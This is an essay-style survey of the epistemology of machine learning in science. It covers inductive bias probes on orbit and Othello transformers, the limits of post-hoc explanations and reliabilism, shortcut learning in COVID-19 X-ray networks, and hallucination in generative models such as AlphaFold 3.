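A single task might be unusually hard for a network, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test. It relies on the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems that, when data are scarce, any learning method has to favour some ways of filling the gaps over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its inductive bias should favour functions of masses, positions and velocities.

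The test, called an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose a theory and list what it counts as the state of the system. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board.
2. Invent many small tasks whose correct answers depend only on the state. For example, assign 0 or 1 at random to each possible board.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a few examples of each task.
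4. Compare its answers on other inputs. Two games that lead to the same board should get the same answer on every task, while games that lead to different boards should not consistently get matching answers.

Several ways of filling the gaps may be compatible with the theory, so there need not be a single correct answer. The probe tests for a pattern across tasks.

The orbit test used 100 tasks based on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. In Othello, the preferred next move of a transformer trained on games was legal about 90% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training had made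 the transformer good at choosing legal moves but had not improved it on either measure.

Further tests suggested that this was because the networks had kept enough information for the task they were trained on but lost some of the rest. When the team fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

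### Newton or Kepler, depending on the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the bins were part of the reason the orbit network had failed. Neighbouring bins stand for neighbouring places, but the network starts with unrelated random numbers for each bin and has to learn which bins are close together. The network that Vafa's team had released had still learned this poorly. It represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds of points, which would make distances hard to calculate.

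Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, but small errors built up until a predicted planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks better at recovering from their own errors. With suitable settings, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

They still did not find Newton's laws until the researchers shortened the context, the number of past positions a network could use. Newton's laws need only two. Over a short time step Δt,

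next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. If a planet has moved from 1 to 3 along some line, it would reach 5 without any force, and gravity changes that slightly. A network that receives only two positions can't trace the whole orbit, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the last term. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

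The team used linear probes to find out what each network calculated. A linear probe searches for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity, such as the force.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Match with gravitational force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Match with the ellipse's shape (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the path | higher | lower |

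The Keplerian network predicted better, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose between the two networks by test score would therefore have rejected the Newtonian one.

Together, the two papers show that a transformer may fail to find a law because of how researchers set it up, not because transformers in general are unable to find it. They also show that networks with very different internal calculations can predict accurately. But Vafa and colleagues tested how a network behaved on new tasks, while Liu and colleagues looked for quantities inside a network. A linear probe can show that information about force is present without showing that the network uses it, and the researcher has to know in advance which quantity to look for. The Newtonian network might still do badly on the test that Vafa and colleagues used.

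Liu's team also used an easier problem, in which every orbit had the same gravitational parameter (G times the sun's mass). If that mass varied, two positions would reveal a planet's location and speed but not how strongly the sun was pulling on it. The team describes a short context as a general assumption that nature works locally, but they chose a length of two because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone studying an unknown system would not know which length to choose, and relying on prediction scores would have led them to the wrong one here.

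### Explaining a network after training

Scientists often try to find out what a network has learned with post-hoc explanation methods, applied after training. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an image's classification. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

Many saliency maps use the slope of the output with respect to each input. Suppose a model calculates x₁ × x₂, so the slope for x₁ equals x₂. The map then shows x₁ as important when x₂ = 5 and irrelevant when x₂ = 0. Both results are correct, but each describes the model only near one input. Some maps are less trustworthy. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods failed a basic test of whether the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights.

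Better methods could fix such faults. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect methods would leave a gap. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model is reliable if its outputs match what happens in the world. Checking this requires only outputs and outcomes.
2. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Checking this requires information about the model.
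3. A claim about a phenomenon's structure says how it works, including its causes and mechanism. Neither check uses information about that structure.
4. Two models can give the same outputs by different means. Both can be perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation.
5. At least one of those explanations then misdescribes the phenomenon, although it passes both checks as well as the other does. Passing them therefore can't justify a claim about structure.

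Suppose a tank of water has two equal holes at the bottom, each of which releases a twentieth of the water per day. One model calculates the total outflow as 0.05S + 0.05S, where S is the amount of water in the tank, and another calculates it as 0.1S. Both are always right, but a faithful explanation of the second model would describe a single outlet, and no measurement of S and the total outflow would reveal the mistake.

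Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. The team confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers helped the networks predict because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The saliency maps accurately showed what the networks relied on, but they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so people needed some knowledge of X-rays and disease to tell that the markers were irrelevant.

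Testing a model at more hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at one of them. DeGrave's team found that patients' positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of their datasets. If sick patients everywhere lay differently from healthy ones, a network that relied on posture would pass every test. Researchers would have to edit the images or find a ward that positions all its patients alike to expose the shortcut.

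McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that such ambiguity is normal where machine learning does best, which is in settings with many variables that stand in for the causes of interest. In such settings, many incompatible mechanisms would produce nearly the same relationships in the data.

Oh and Jin's conclusion is hard to dispute, but Oreskes and colleagues had already made a similar point about equation-based models. Oh and Jin's claim about perfect models also needs a qualification, because they count counterfactual relations, meaning what would happen if something changed, as part of a phenomenon's structure. A model that correctly predicts the effect of every possible change to its inputs gets some of those relations right. Both tank models correctly predict the effect of adding water. Their predictions differ only for what would happen if someone plugged one of the holes, which is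 not an input to either model.

### Where the missing evidence comes from

Oh and Jin think a reliable model with a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about how a phenomenon works. Scientists then need evidence from outside the model to decide whether to take the hypothesis seriously, and more evidence to accept it as a how-actually explanation. This evidence may be an established theory, an experiment on the phenomenon, or results from a similar system that scientists already understand.

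Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on observations of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation, using theory to supply evidence of the mechanism that accurate prediction did not provide. They had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between bodies, and they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". That is slightly harsh, because the researchers had not built in how gravity depends on mass and distance. The built-in laws ruled out many possible mechanisms, and the data helped choose among the rest.

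Beisbart uses weather forecasting to explain how an ordinary network differs from a physics-based model, which starts from known laws. The network's prediction amounts to an argument: the weather now is x; later weather depends on x in the way the network calculates; so the later weather will be y. A record of accurate predictions supports the second premise, at least for things people can observe. But that premise is not a known law, and it doesn't describe a cause or mechanism in any form scientists can recognise. The network may contain an explanation, but scientists who have only trained and tested it usually can't tell.

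Experiments can also provide evidence that a model has the right mechanism, though often with help from theory. Sun's team retrained a weather network on data without strong cyclones and found which storms the network needed to learn from, but they needed meteorology to connect that finding about the network to the atmosphere.

A critic might object that if modellers allowed only networks whose parts correspond to known causes, a faithful explanation of the network would have to describe the real structure. Oh and Jin reply that the modellers would then have supplied the structure themselves. Such a network could still carry out each step differently from the phenomenon. This is a fair reply to the claim that the network discovered the whole mechanism, but it matters less to a scientist who has good evidence for the main causes and wants to learn the details from data.

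### Does reliability require the right mechanism?

On one view, accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism, because only the outputs matter for prediction. Oh and Jin accept that a good track record can justify believing a prediction without any explanation of why it is right. Reliabilists take a similar view. The orbit networks support this view, since the Keplerian network predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one.

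The other answer is that a model with the wrong mechanism is likely to fail when conditions change, as the X-ray networks did at new hospitals. In Othello, networks that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar situations better. If a passing star pulled a planet into a new orbit, a network that fitted an ellipse to 100 earlier positions would be using mostly positions from the old orbit, while a network that used only the last two could adjust almost at once.

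The mechanism also matters to people who want to change an outcome as well as predict it. If a network diagnoses disease from posture, changing the patient's posture will change the diagnosis without treating the disease.

The two answers concern different ranges of use, so they conflict less than they seem to. A network that relies on posture is reliable as long as sick and healthy patients lie in different positions, but becomes unreliable when a hospital adopts a single position for everyone. The hospital could discover this by retesting the network after the change. If it knew beforehand what the network relied on, it could predict the failure and avoid some wrong diagnoses. Knowing the mechanism is therefore most valuable where tests are impossible or come too late, though it does not guarantee accurate predictions, as the failure of the early ozone models showed.

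How much of this knowledge to demand depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that higher stakes call for both stronger outside evidence about a model and more transparency within it. Opacity therefore matters more here than in Sullivan's earlier argument. An astronomer pointing a telescope may need only the Keplerian network, while a hospital about to change its X-ray procedure has good reason to find out what its network bases its predictions on.

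## Whether a good track record justifies belief in a model's output

A hospital can know how often its diagnostic network has been right without knowing what the network relies on. Whether that record justifies a doctor in believing the next diagnosis depends on what justification requires. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. On this view, called process reliabilism, the believer doesn't have to know how the process works or be able to prove that it is reliable.

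Reliabilism has an obvious appeal for people who use models they can't inspect. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the view with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. Two birdwatchers, a novice and an expert, see a pink-spotted flycatcher and both identify it correctly. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert couldn't explain how the brain matches the sight to a memory. A network trained on millions of bird pictures seems to be in the expert's position. Smart and colleagues think that people who rely on machine learning are generally reliabilists without realising it.

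Some processes are reliable only in their usual surroundings. Dragonflies, for example, find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light more strongly, so they sometimes land in pools of oil and get stuck. Whether their method is reliable depends on which pools we count, because it fails more often when more of them contain oil.

### Reliable over which cases?

Philosophers have usually assumed that every actual use of a process counts towards its reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that almost no image classifier is reliable by this standard. Many possible images are meaningless static, which a network will still label. Networks can also fail on realistic images. When researchers rotated pictures of vehicles, a network misclassified 97% of the poses and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Buijsman thinks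 people can still get justified beliefs from such networks, and that reliability therefore has to be measured over a narrower range of cases.

Choosing the range is hard because every case belongs to many groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose a network correctly diagnoses 95% of 1,000 test patients, but only 70% of the 100 who are over 80. Whether a doctor is justified in believing its diagnosis of an 85-year-old then depends on which of the two figures applies.

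Buijsman would choose the 70% figure, because the range should consist of inputs similar to the actual one. A doctor who had seen only the overall score might be blameless for trusting the diagnosis, but would still have less justification than the score suggests. Gaps this large have been found in programs that classify gender from photographs of faces, which were about 99% accurate for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group they classified least accurately.

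The content of the answer matters as well. The table divides the 100 older patients by what the network said and what was true.

| | Has the disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Network says "disease" | 10 | 20 |
| Network says "healthy" | 10 | 60 |

The network is right about 70 of the 100 patients, but only 10 of its 30 "disease" answers are correct (33%), compared with 60 of its 70 "healthy" answers (86%). Buijsman would measure the reliability of a "disease" answer over every case where the network either gave that answer or should have given it. This adds the 10 patients whose disease it missed, so the figure becomes 10 out of 40, or 25%. For a doctor who already has a "disease" answer, the 33% seems more relevant, since the missed patients all got a "healthy" answer. The 25% better measures whether the network can detect the disease.

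If someone narrowed the range to a single patient, the network would be either 100% or 0% accurate, and reliability would be the same thing as truth. Another philosopher, Jack Lyons, gives the example of multiplying two numbers by adding them. This works for 2 × 2, but it would be odd to call it a reliable method for that calculation. Buijsman therefore wants a reasonably large range, chosen by similarity and not by where the process succeeds, and adds that the success must not be an accident.

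Similarity needs a measure. One that Buijsman considers is

distance = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

where xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of feature k in the two cases and mₖ is how much that feature typically varies. If ages typically vary by 10 years and blood pressure by 15 points, two patients who differ by 5 years and 15 points are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 apart. Nothing in the formula determines how far apart two patients can be and still count as similar.

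Even with a cutoff, the most relevant range usually has the least evidence. If the network gave 70 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 61% to 79%. If only ten test patients closely resemble the one in front of the doctor, and the network was right about seven of them, the interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

### What a record can show by itself

Goldman's theory allows a belief to be justified even if nobody has checked the process behind it. But a scientist deciding whether to use a network needs some reason to think it reliable. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone, or "brute induction", is not enough.

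Duede sets aside the record of deep learning in general, since nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished. A particular network's score on held-out data is better evidence, but D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use. Duede adds that real data often have fat tails, meaning extreme or unusual cases are much more common than in a bell curve. If 200 kinds of odd case each make up one case in 2,000, together they make up 10% of all cases, but a test set of 1,000 cases contains on average only half an example of each kind.

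Even with fat tails, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the overall share of right answers under its usual assumptions, but that doesn't establish how reliable the model is on any one kind of unusual case. The inequality also doesn't cover errors with no upper limit, such as those in predicting flood losses, where a single enormous miss can outweigh all the errors in the test.

Scorzato makes the more general claim that predictions alone, however impressive, never warrant trust in a model. If a lottery has 14 million possible draws and a different theory predicts each one, one theory will make a very precise and correct prediction, but nobody should believe that theory. This is a counterexample to the view that correct predictions are enough, which can be called strong predictivism.

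Probability theory explains why. Let N be the number of theories and p the probability, before the draw, that one of them is true, shared equally among them. If none is true, every draw is equally likely. The probability that the winning theory is true is then

(p/N) / (p/N + (1 − p)/N) = p

If p was one in a million, the winning theory's probability is now one in a million. Its success has ruled out its rivals but is no evidence that this sort of theory works. If the theory also correctly predicted the following week's draw, its probability would rise to p / (p + (1 − p)/N), or about 93%. The second success is much stronger evidence because nobody chose the theory after seeing that result.

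The lottery is therefore a good argument against trusting a model on the basis of the success that got it selected. Scorzato notes that published results have been selected in this way, and that entries to machine-learning competitions are strongly biased by the entrants' knowledge and preferred methods. The argument is weaker against a network that has correctly predicted thousands of new cases. It could still fail if conditions changed, just as the theory that predicted two draws could fail if the organisers replaced the machine.

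Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, give more weight to successful prediction. The "no miracles" argument holds that scientific theories succeed because they are approximately true, since this is the best explanation of their success. They conclude that if this argument is sound, a version of it applies to networks such as AlphaFold 2, which may accurately represent critical aspects of what they model. The results on planetary orbits are compatible with this conclusion, but the network with the best predictions represented the ellipse well and gravity less well, so predictive success doesn't reveal which aspects a model has got right.

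### Instruments and experts

Scientists often rely on things they don't understand, and a network may seem to be another example. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone could properly explain how lenses bend light, and people used mercury thermometers long before they had a theory of why mercury expands. Duede argues that their trust was justified because a physical process connected the instrument to the world. Once users had found the conditions in which the instrument worked, they could rely on that process without understanding it.

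A finished network has no such connection. It is a mathematical function that someone with enough time could calculate by hand, which makes it more like a computer simulation. But scientists trust simulations because they know which principles the program applies and when those principles hold. They know what arithmetic a network performs, but not what general rule, if any, that arithmetic implements.

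Early thermometer users also relied on induction, but they had a better basis for it than users of a neural network do. Mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 10 and 20 degrees will be close to right at 15. Adversarial examples show that a network can be right about one image and wrong about another that looks identical. The difference may be smaller for a network with a few well-understood inputs and a smooth response to them.

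Duede also rejects the comparison with human experts. A physicist may believe a theorem without following the proof because the mathematician who proved it has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the work. The reputation and the review count because they indicate that somebody has checked the proof. As the philosopher John Hardwig put it, a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Even if we say that a network has reasons for its output, nobody can evaluate them. A saliency map helps us guess what the network responds to, but scientists don't usually assess a colleague's claim by guessing how the colleague would have answered a slightly different question.

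This describes mathematicians better than birdwatchers. Feldman's expert birdwatcher can't fully explain how they recognize a bird either, yet we accept the identification. Some scientific expertise is like this, and a record of correct answers may be most of the evidence other people have for trusting it.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but only with a new kind of justification, perhaps one based on experiments that treat the network itself as an object of study. Duede leaves the details to future work.

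### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, offers a more specific account called computational reliabilism. It says that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs most of the time. This tendency is more than a good record so far. Evidence of it comes from "reliability indicators", which are features of how people build, use and assess the algorithm.

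Durán's main example is baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used software from the company BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help patients. The software combines research papers and biomedical data in a graph of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. It identified baricitinib, which acts on one protein that helps the virus enter cells and on others involved in inflammation. The table gives Durán's three kinds of indicator and how each applies to this case.

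| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Baricitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Testing, data handling, and methods that have worked before | A search method with a good record on graphs |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge and established theory built into the algorithm | Known links between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication and testing by other people | Objections from other doctors, followed by more research |

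Ennio Favalli and colleagues objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. Richardson's team largely agreed that this was a concern for some patients, and research on the drug continued.

Durán compares the indicators to our reasons for trusting a microscope. We rely on the laws of optics used to build it, the training of the person using it, and a scientific community able to question what that person reports. None of this requires tracing how a particular image formed. In the same way, Richardson's team could be justified in believing the software's suggestion without following every step that led to it.

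On this account, a high score is not enough to justify belief in a model's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its area under the curve was 0.954. Durán treats this as roughly 95% accuracy, but strictly it means that the network would give the criminal the higher score in 95.4% of random pairs containing one photograph from each group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network had detected a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference may have had nothing to do with crime.

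Durán concludes that the network performed well technically but had no connection to research on crime, so its outputs don't justify calling anyone a criminal. An ordinary reliabilist could reach the same conclusion by considering what share of the people examined are criminals. In the photographs, the share was about 40%. If it were only 1%, and the network were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, then out of 10,000 people it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six of those flagged would be a criminal.

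### Can the indicators be weighed?

Durán admits that the theory doesn't say how much each indicator counts or what to do when indicators conflict, which is a serious gap. If Wu and Zhang's network scored 0.95 for technical performance and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds of indicator, its total would be 0.78 with 80% of the weight on technical performance, but 0.38 with equal weights. Durán calls technical performance and scientific practice each necessary but not sufficient, which suggests setting a minimum for each kind instead of adding up the scores. That would rule out Wu and Zhang's network, but someone would still have to choose the minimums.

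Some of the indicators also seem to make transparency necessary again. Judging whether an algorithm uses established theory properly requires knowing a good deal about what is inside it. BenevolentAI's graph could show why baricitinib looked better than other drugs, and Durán gives the graph as an example of transparency. A defender could reasonably distinguish knowing what people built into a program from tracing how it reached one output, but this distinction helps least with the models that prompted the debate. A typical neural network has little theory built in, so its users have to rely mostly on technical tests and on the judgement of other scientists.

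Baricitinib is also an awkward example because doctors didn't have to trust the software's output without testing it. As Scorzato points out, when researchers test a model's suggestions independently, the test has to be reliable, while the model only makes the search more efficient. Richardson's team may have been justified in believing that baricitinib was worth testing, but believing that it worked required a trial.

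### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, who defined opacity, raised another problem for reliabilists. A single error may be bad enough to make us stop trusting an algorithm, even if it barely changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) uses the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed when converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The software had worked on every earlier flight, so judged only by how often it had failed, it was reliable.

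Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error doesn't recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may be bad luck, and we can still call the algorithm reliable. If it does recur, it is almost certainly systematic. Very few of a neural network's mistakes would count as bad luck under this test, because a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input and so will usually repeat its errors.

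When errors are systematic, Durán looks for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Tests of a face-recognition program became inadequate when people started wearing masks. A program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as misusing drugs because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, an error nobody had checked for. One remedy is to claim reliability only for stated conditions. This would have helped with masks, which everyone could see, but it is hard to state a condition about pets before anyone has thought of the problem.

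### Being right by luck

A belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock reading 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 forms a true belief from a normally reliable source, but doesn't know the time. Many philosophers explain this with the safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong, meaning that the belief is also true in similar situations where they would still hold it. Had the person looked a minute later, they would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong.

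Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a network can be reliable and still fail this condition. If 2% of patients have a disease, a network that labels every patient healthy is right about 98% of the time, but its answers don't depend on anyone's health. Shortcut learning causes a less obvious version of this problem. The COVID-19 networks discussed earlier relied partly on how much space appeared above a patient's shoulders. Such a network may correctly diagnose an infected patient, but it might have given the same answer if the patient had been healthy and stood in the same position. DeGrave's team made test images by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 patients, and the network did worse on them.

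The condition doesn't forbid every use of an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh describes a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is either 0 or 1. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The model therefore uses y but is never wrong because of it. If an explanation method highlighted y, that would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a fault.

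Safety also depends on where people use the model. A network that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 can be safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. In a hospital where SARS is common, even its correct COVID-19 diagnoses are unsafe, because each patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh treats adversarial attacks the same way. They matter if they are likely where the model is used, but their mere possibility doesn't prevent knowledge, just as the possibility of a convincing lie doesn't stop us from learning from other people.

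The safety condition is hard to turn into a test because someone has to decide which situations are similar. If a patient moves a few centimetres between two X-rays, nearly every pixel may change, and Buijsman's distance formula, applied to pixels, would put the images far apart. A radiologist would say they were nearly the same, so applying the condition takes some knowledge of the field.

Vandenburgh thinks we should trust a model only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. This seems too strict for many decisions. A farmer who brings in the harvest because of a 90% chance of rain doesn't know that it will rain, but acts sensibly. A doctor can also reasonably order a second test because of a result she doesn't know to be correct. The requirement is more plausible when someone intends to stop investigating and act on the output alone.

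### Decisions that people can challenge

In court, for example, statistical evidence may not be enough. Philosophers discuss a case in which a bus has caused a crash and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The belief that a Blue Bus was responsible would be correct in 80% of such cases, yet most people think it would be wrong to hold the company liable without more evidence.

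Smart and colleagues make a related argument about algorithms that affect people's lives. They accept that reliabilism can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it can justify every use of that output. One of their examples is COMPAS, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A score may reflect how often people in a group of 10,000 were arrested again, but it can't explain why this prisoner would be. A prisoner with a high score also can't add relevant circumstances that the model left out. Smart and colleagues hold that a decision is morally justified only if it is open to challenge and someone is answerable for it, and a model's accuracy doesn't meet either condition.

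This doesn't mean that the model itself must be transparent. Smart and colleagues recommend adding human procedures that let a person dispute the result and require somebody to respond. A judge could hear new evidence without knowing how the program calculated the score. But the judge would find it difficult to decide how much that evidence should change the score without knowing whether the program had already taken it into account. For example, a prisoner who has just found a job could reasonably want to know whether the program counted them as unemployed.

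This objection would hold even if the model were more reliable. If a program were right about 99 prisoners in 100, the one it got wrong would still have a claim to be heard, and nobody could tell from the scores which prisoner that was.

### The comparison with drugs

Medicine seems to offer a precedent for relying on something that works without knowing how. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors do this routinely. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how treatments work have also led doctors to use some that turned out not to help. London concluded that carefully testing whether a medical algorithm is accurate matters more than being able to explain it.

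The case of baricitinib supports part of this argument. The software's account of how the drug might work was a reason to test it. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which reported in 2022, randomly assigned more than 8,000 hospital patients to baricitinib or usual care alone. Within 28 days, 12% of the baricitinib group had died, compared with 14% of the others. That result would be evidence for the drug even if the software's account were wrong.

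A network's test score and a trial provide different kinds of evidence. A trial changes what happens to patients and measures the result, while most tests of networks compare predictions with existing records. Durán describes a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but the records reflected the care those patients had received in hospital. Suppose that 5% of them die with intensive treatment and 20% would die without it. A network that predicts a 5% death rate will score well on past records. If doctors then send these patients home because of its prediction, the death rate could rise to 20%.

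Drugs also tend to work more consistently across hospitals than networks do. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, and human bodies are broadly similar, although doctors still have to watch for exceptions such as patients with weak immune systems. The COVID-19 networks, by contrast, did much worse at new hospitals. Similarly, Durán reports that only a fraction of the cancer treatments IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended in South Korea and Denmark came close to what local doctors considered best. Such disagreement is a reason not to assume that a program's success in one country will carry over to another, although it doesn't prove that the program is wrong.

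These differences are reasons not to treat a good test score as if it were a successful drug trial, but researchers can still run real trials of networks. A hospital could show the pneumonia network's predictions to a randomly chosen group of its doctors, then compare death rates between their patients and those of the other doctors. If doctors who saw the predictions were sending asthmatic patients home too early, the hospital could detect this from the deaths even if nobody understood the network. It could avoid those deaths by asking beforehand why asthma appeared to protect people from pneumonia.

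## How checks around generative models catch their errors

The RECOVERY trial tested baricitinib without relying on the software that had suggested it. Philosophers would place the software in the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the trial in the context of justification, where they find out whether the ideas are right. Duede (2022) uses this distinction in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* to argue that a network's opacity often doesn't matter. If scientists use a network only to choose which ideas to pursue, and then establish each idea by other means, their conclusion doesn't depend on the network.

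One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were linked to an algebraic one called its signature, but didn't know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how sensitive the network's loss was to each geometric quantity, which narrowed the search to three, and used these to form a conjecture. The first version was false, so they corrected it and proved the new one, and the proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

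Proofs that a computer can check take this separation furthest. In September 2026, OpenAI used some 10,000 AI agents to prove that a smooth force can drive a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equation to infinite velocity in a finite time. Schneider (2026) reports in *Headlines and inside stories* that the proof checker Lean verified the result, so mathematicians can accept it without trusting the agents.

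### What testing the candidates misses

Testing exposes bad candidates but doesn't reveal good ones that the model never proposed. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 compounds would work against a disease. The model proposes 100 of the compounds, and laboratory tests show that 12 work. The tests have caught all 88 false suggestions, but eight useful compounds remain among the 9,900 that nobody tested. Testing 1,000 of those at random would find, on average, fewer than one of the eight.

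The omissions may also follow a pattern. Song (2026) warns in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge* that AI tends to follow mainstream data and neglect marginal data, which are often the source of new knowledge. AlphaFold, for example, compares each protein with related ones, so it is less accurate for rare proteins with few known relatives. A biologist who looked for drug targets only among its most confident predictions would keep overlooking the same kinds of protein.

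Laboratories can't test everything a model proposes. In a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (reported in Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). A laboratory that tests only the top ten of 100 suggestions relies on the model's ranking.

Biologists often use AlphaFold's predictions without testing them. Zakharova points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that they usually take a structure from the public database and build on it. In drug discovery, another program may design molecules to fit the predicted structure, and the first laboratory tests are of those molecules. If a molecule fails, the cause may be an incorrect structure, a poor choice of target or a flaw in the molecule's design.

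Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, and gives protein folding as an example. Scientists who use a network this way need a way to catch its errors without testing every output by experiment.

### Why generative models make plausible errors

A generative model produces something with many parts, such as an essay, a protein structure or a weather map, whereas a classifier picks a label from a list. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes hallucinations as errors that a model produces itself rather than merely inherits from its training data. In medical imaging, for example, generative models have added fracture-like lines to pictures of unbroken bones.

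AlphaFold 3 and GenCast are both diffusion models. To train one, programmers add random noise to real examples, and the network learns to recover the originals. To generate something new, the computer starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step, so different starting noise leads to different results.

Diffusion models can produce sharp detail even where the data provide little information. Networks trained to minimize squared error tend to forecast an average of the possible outcomes. A diffusion model instead produces a detailed map of one outcome, with no sign on the map that another was just as likely. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes the same property in that model. Each predicted structure has well-defined local details, such as bond geometry, even when the predicted positions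 of the atoms are uncertain.

Local details are easier for a model to learn than how the parts fit together. During AlphaFold 3's training, its scores for structure within a single chain reached 97% of their maximum in the first 20,000 steps, while its score for how two proteins fit together took 60,000 steps to reach that level. Rathkopf notes that generative models often produce results whose parts look right but don't fit together, so someone who inspects a protein piece by piece can miss the mistake.

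### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers argue that no generative model can avoid hallucination. One argument is that training data covers too few of the possible outputs. Proteins, for example, are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. A few hundred thousand training examples cover almost none of them, and the model has to fill in the rest.

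Another argument is that real examples tend to form separate clusters in the space of possible outputs, but neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which blur the gaps between clusters. Rathkopf describes an experiment in which Sumukh Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points from eight well-separated clusters. The model also generated points between the clusters, where there had been no data. The team could remove 95% of these errors by discarding outputs that seemed to lie far from the training data.

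Rathkopf objects that this filter would work poorly in science, because a discovery may also lie between known clusters. Whether an output is an error depends on the target system and on what people take the output to show. A website of computer-generated cat images misleads visitors who think the animals exist, but not those who only want to know what cats look like.

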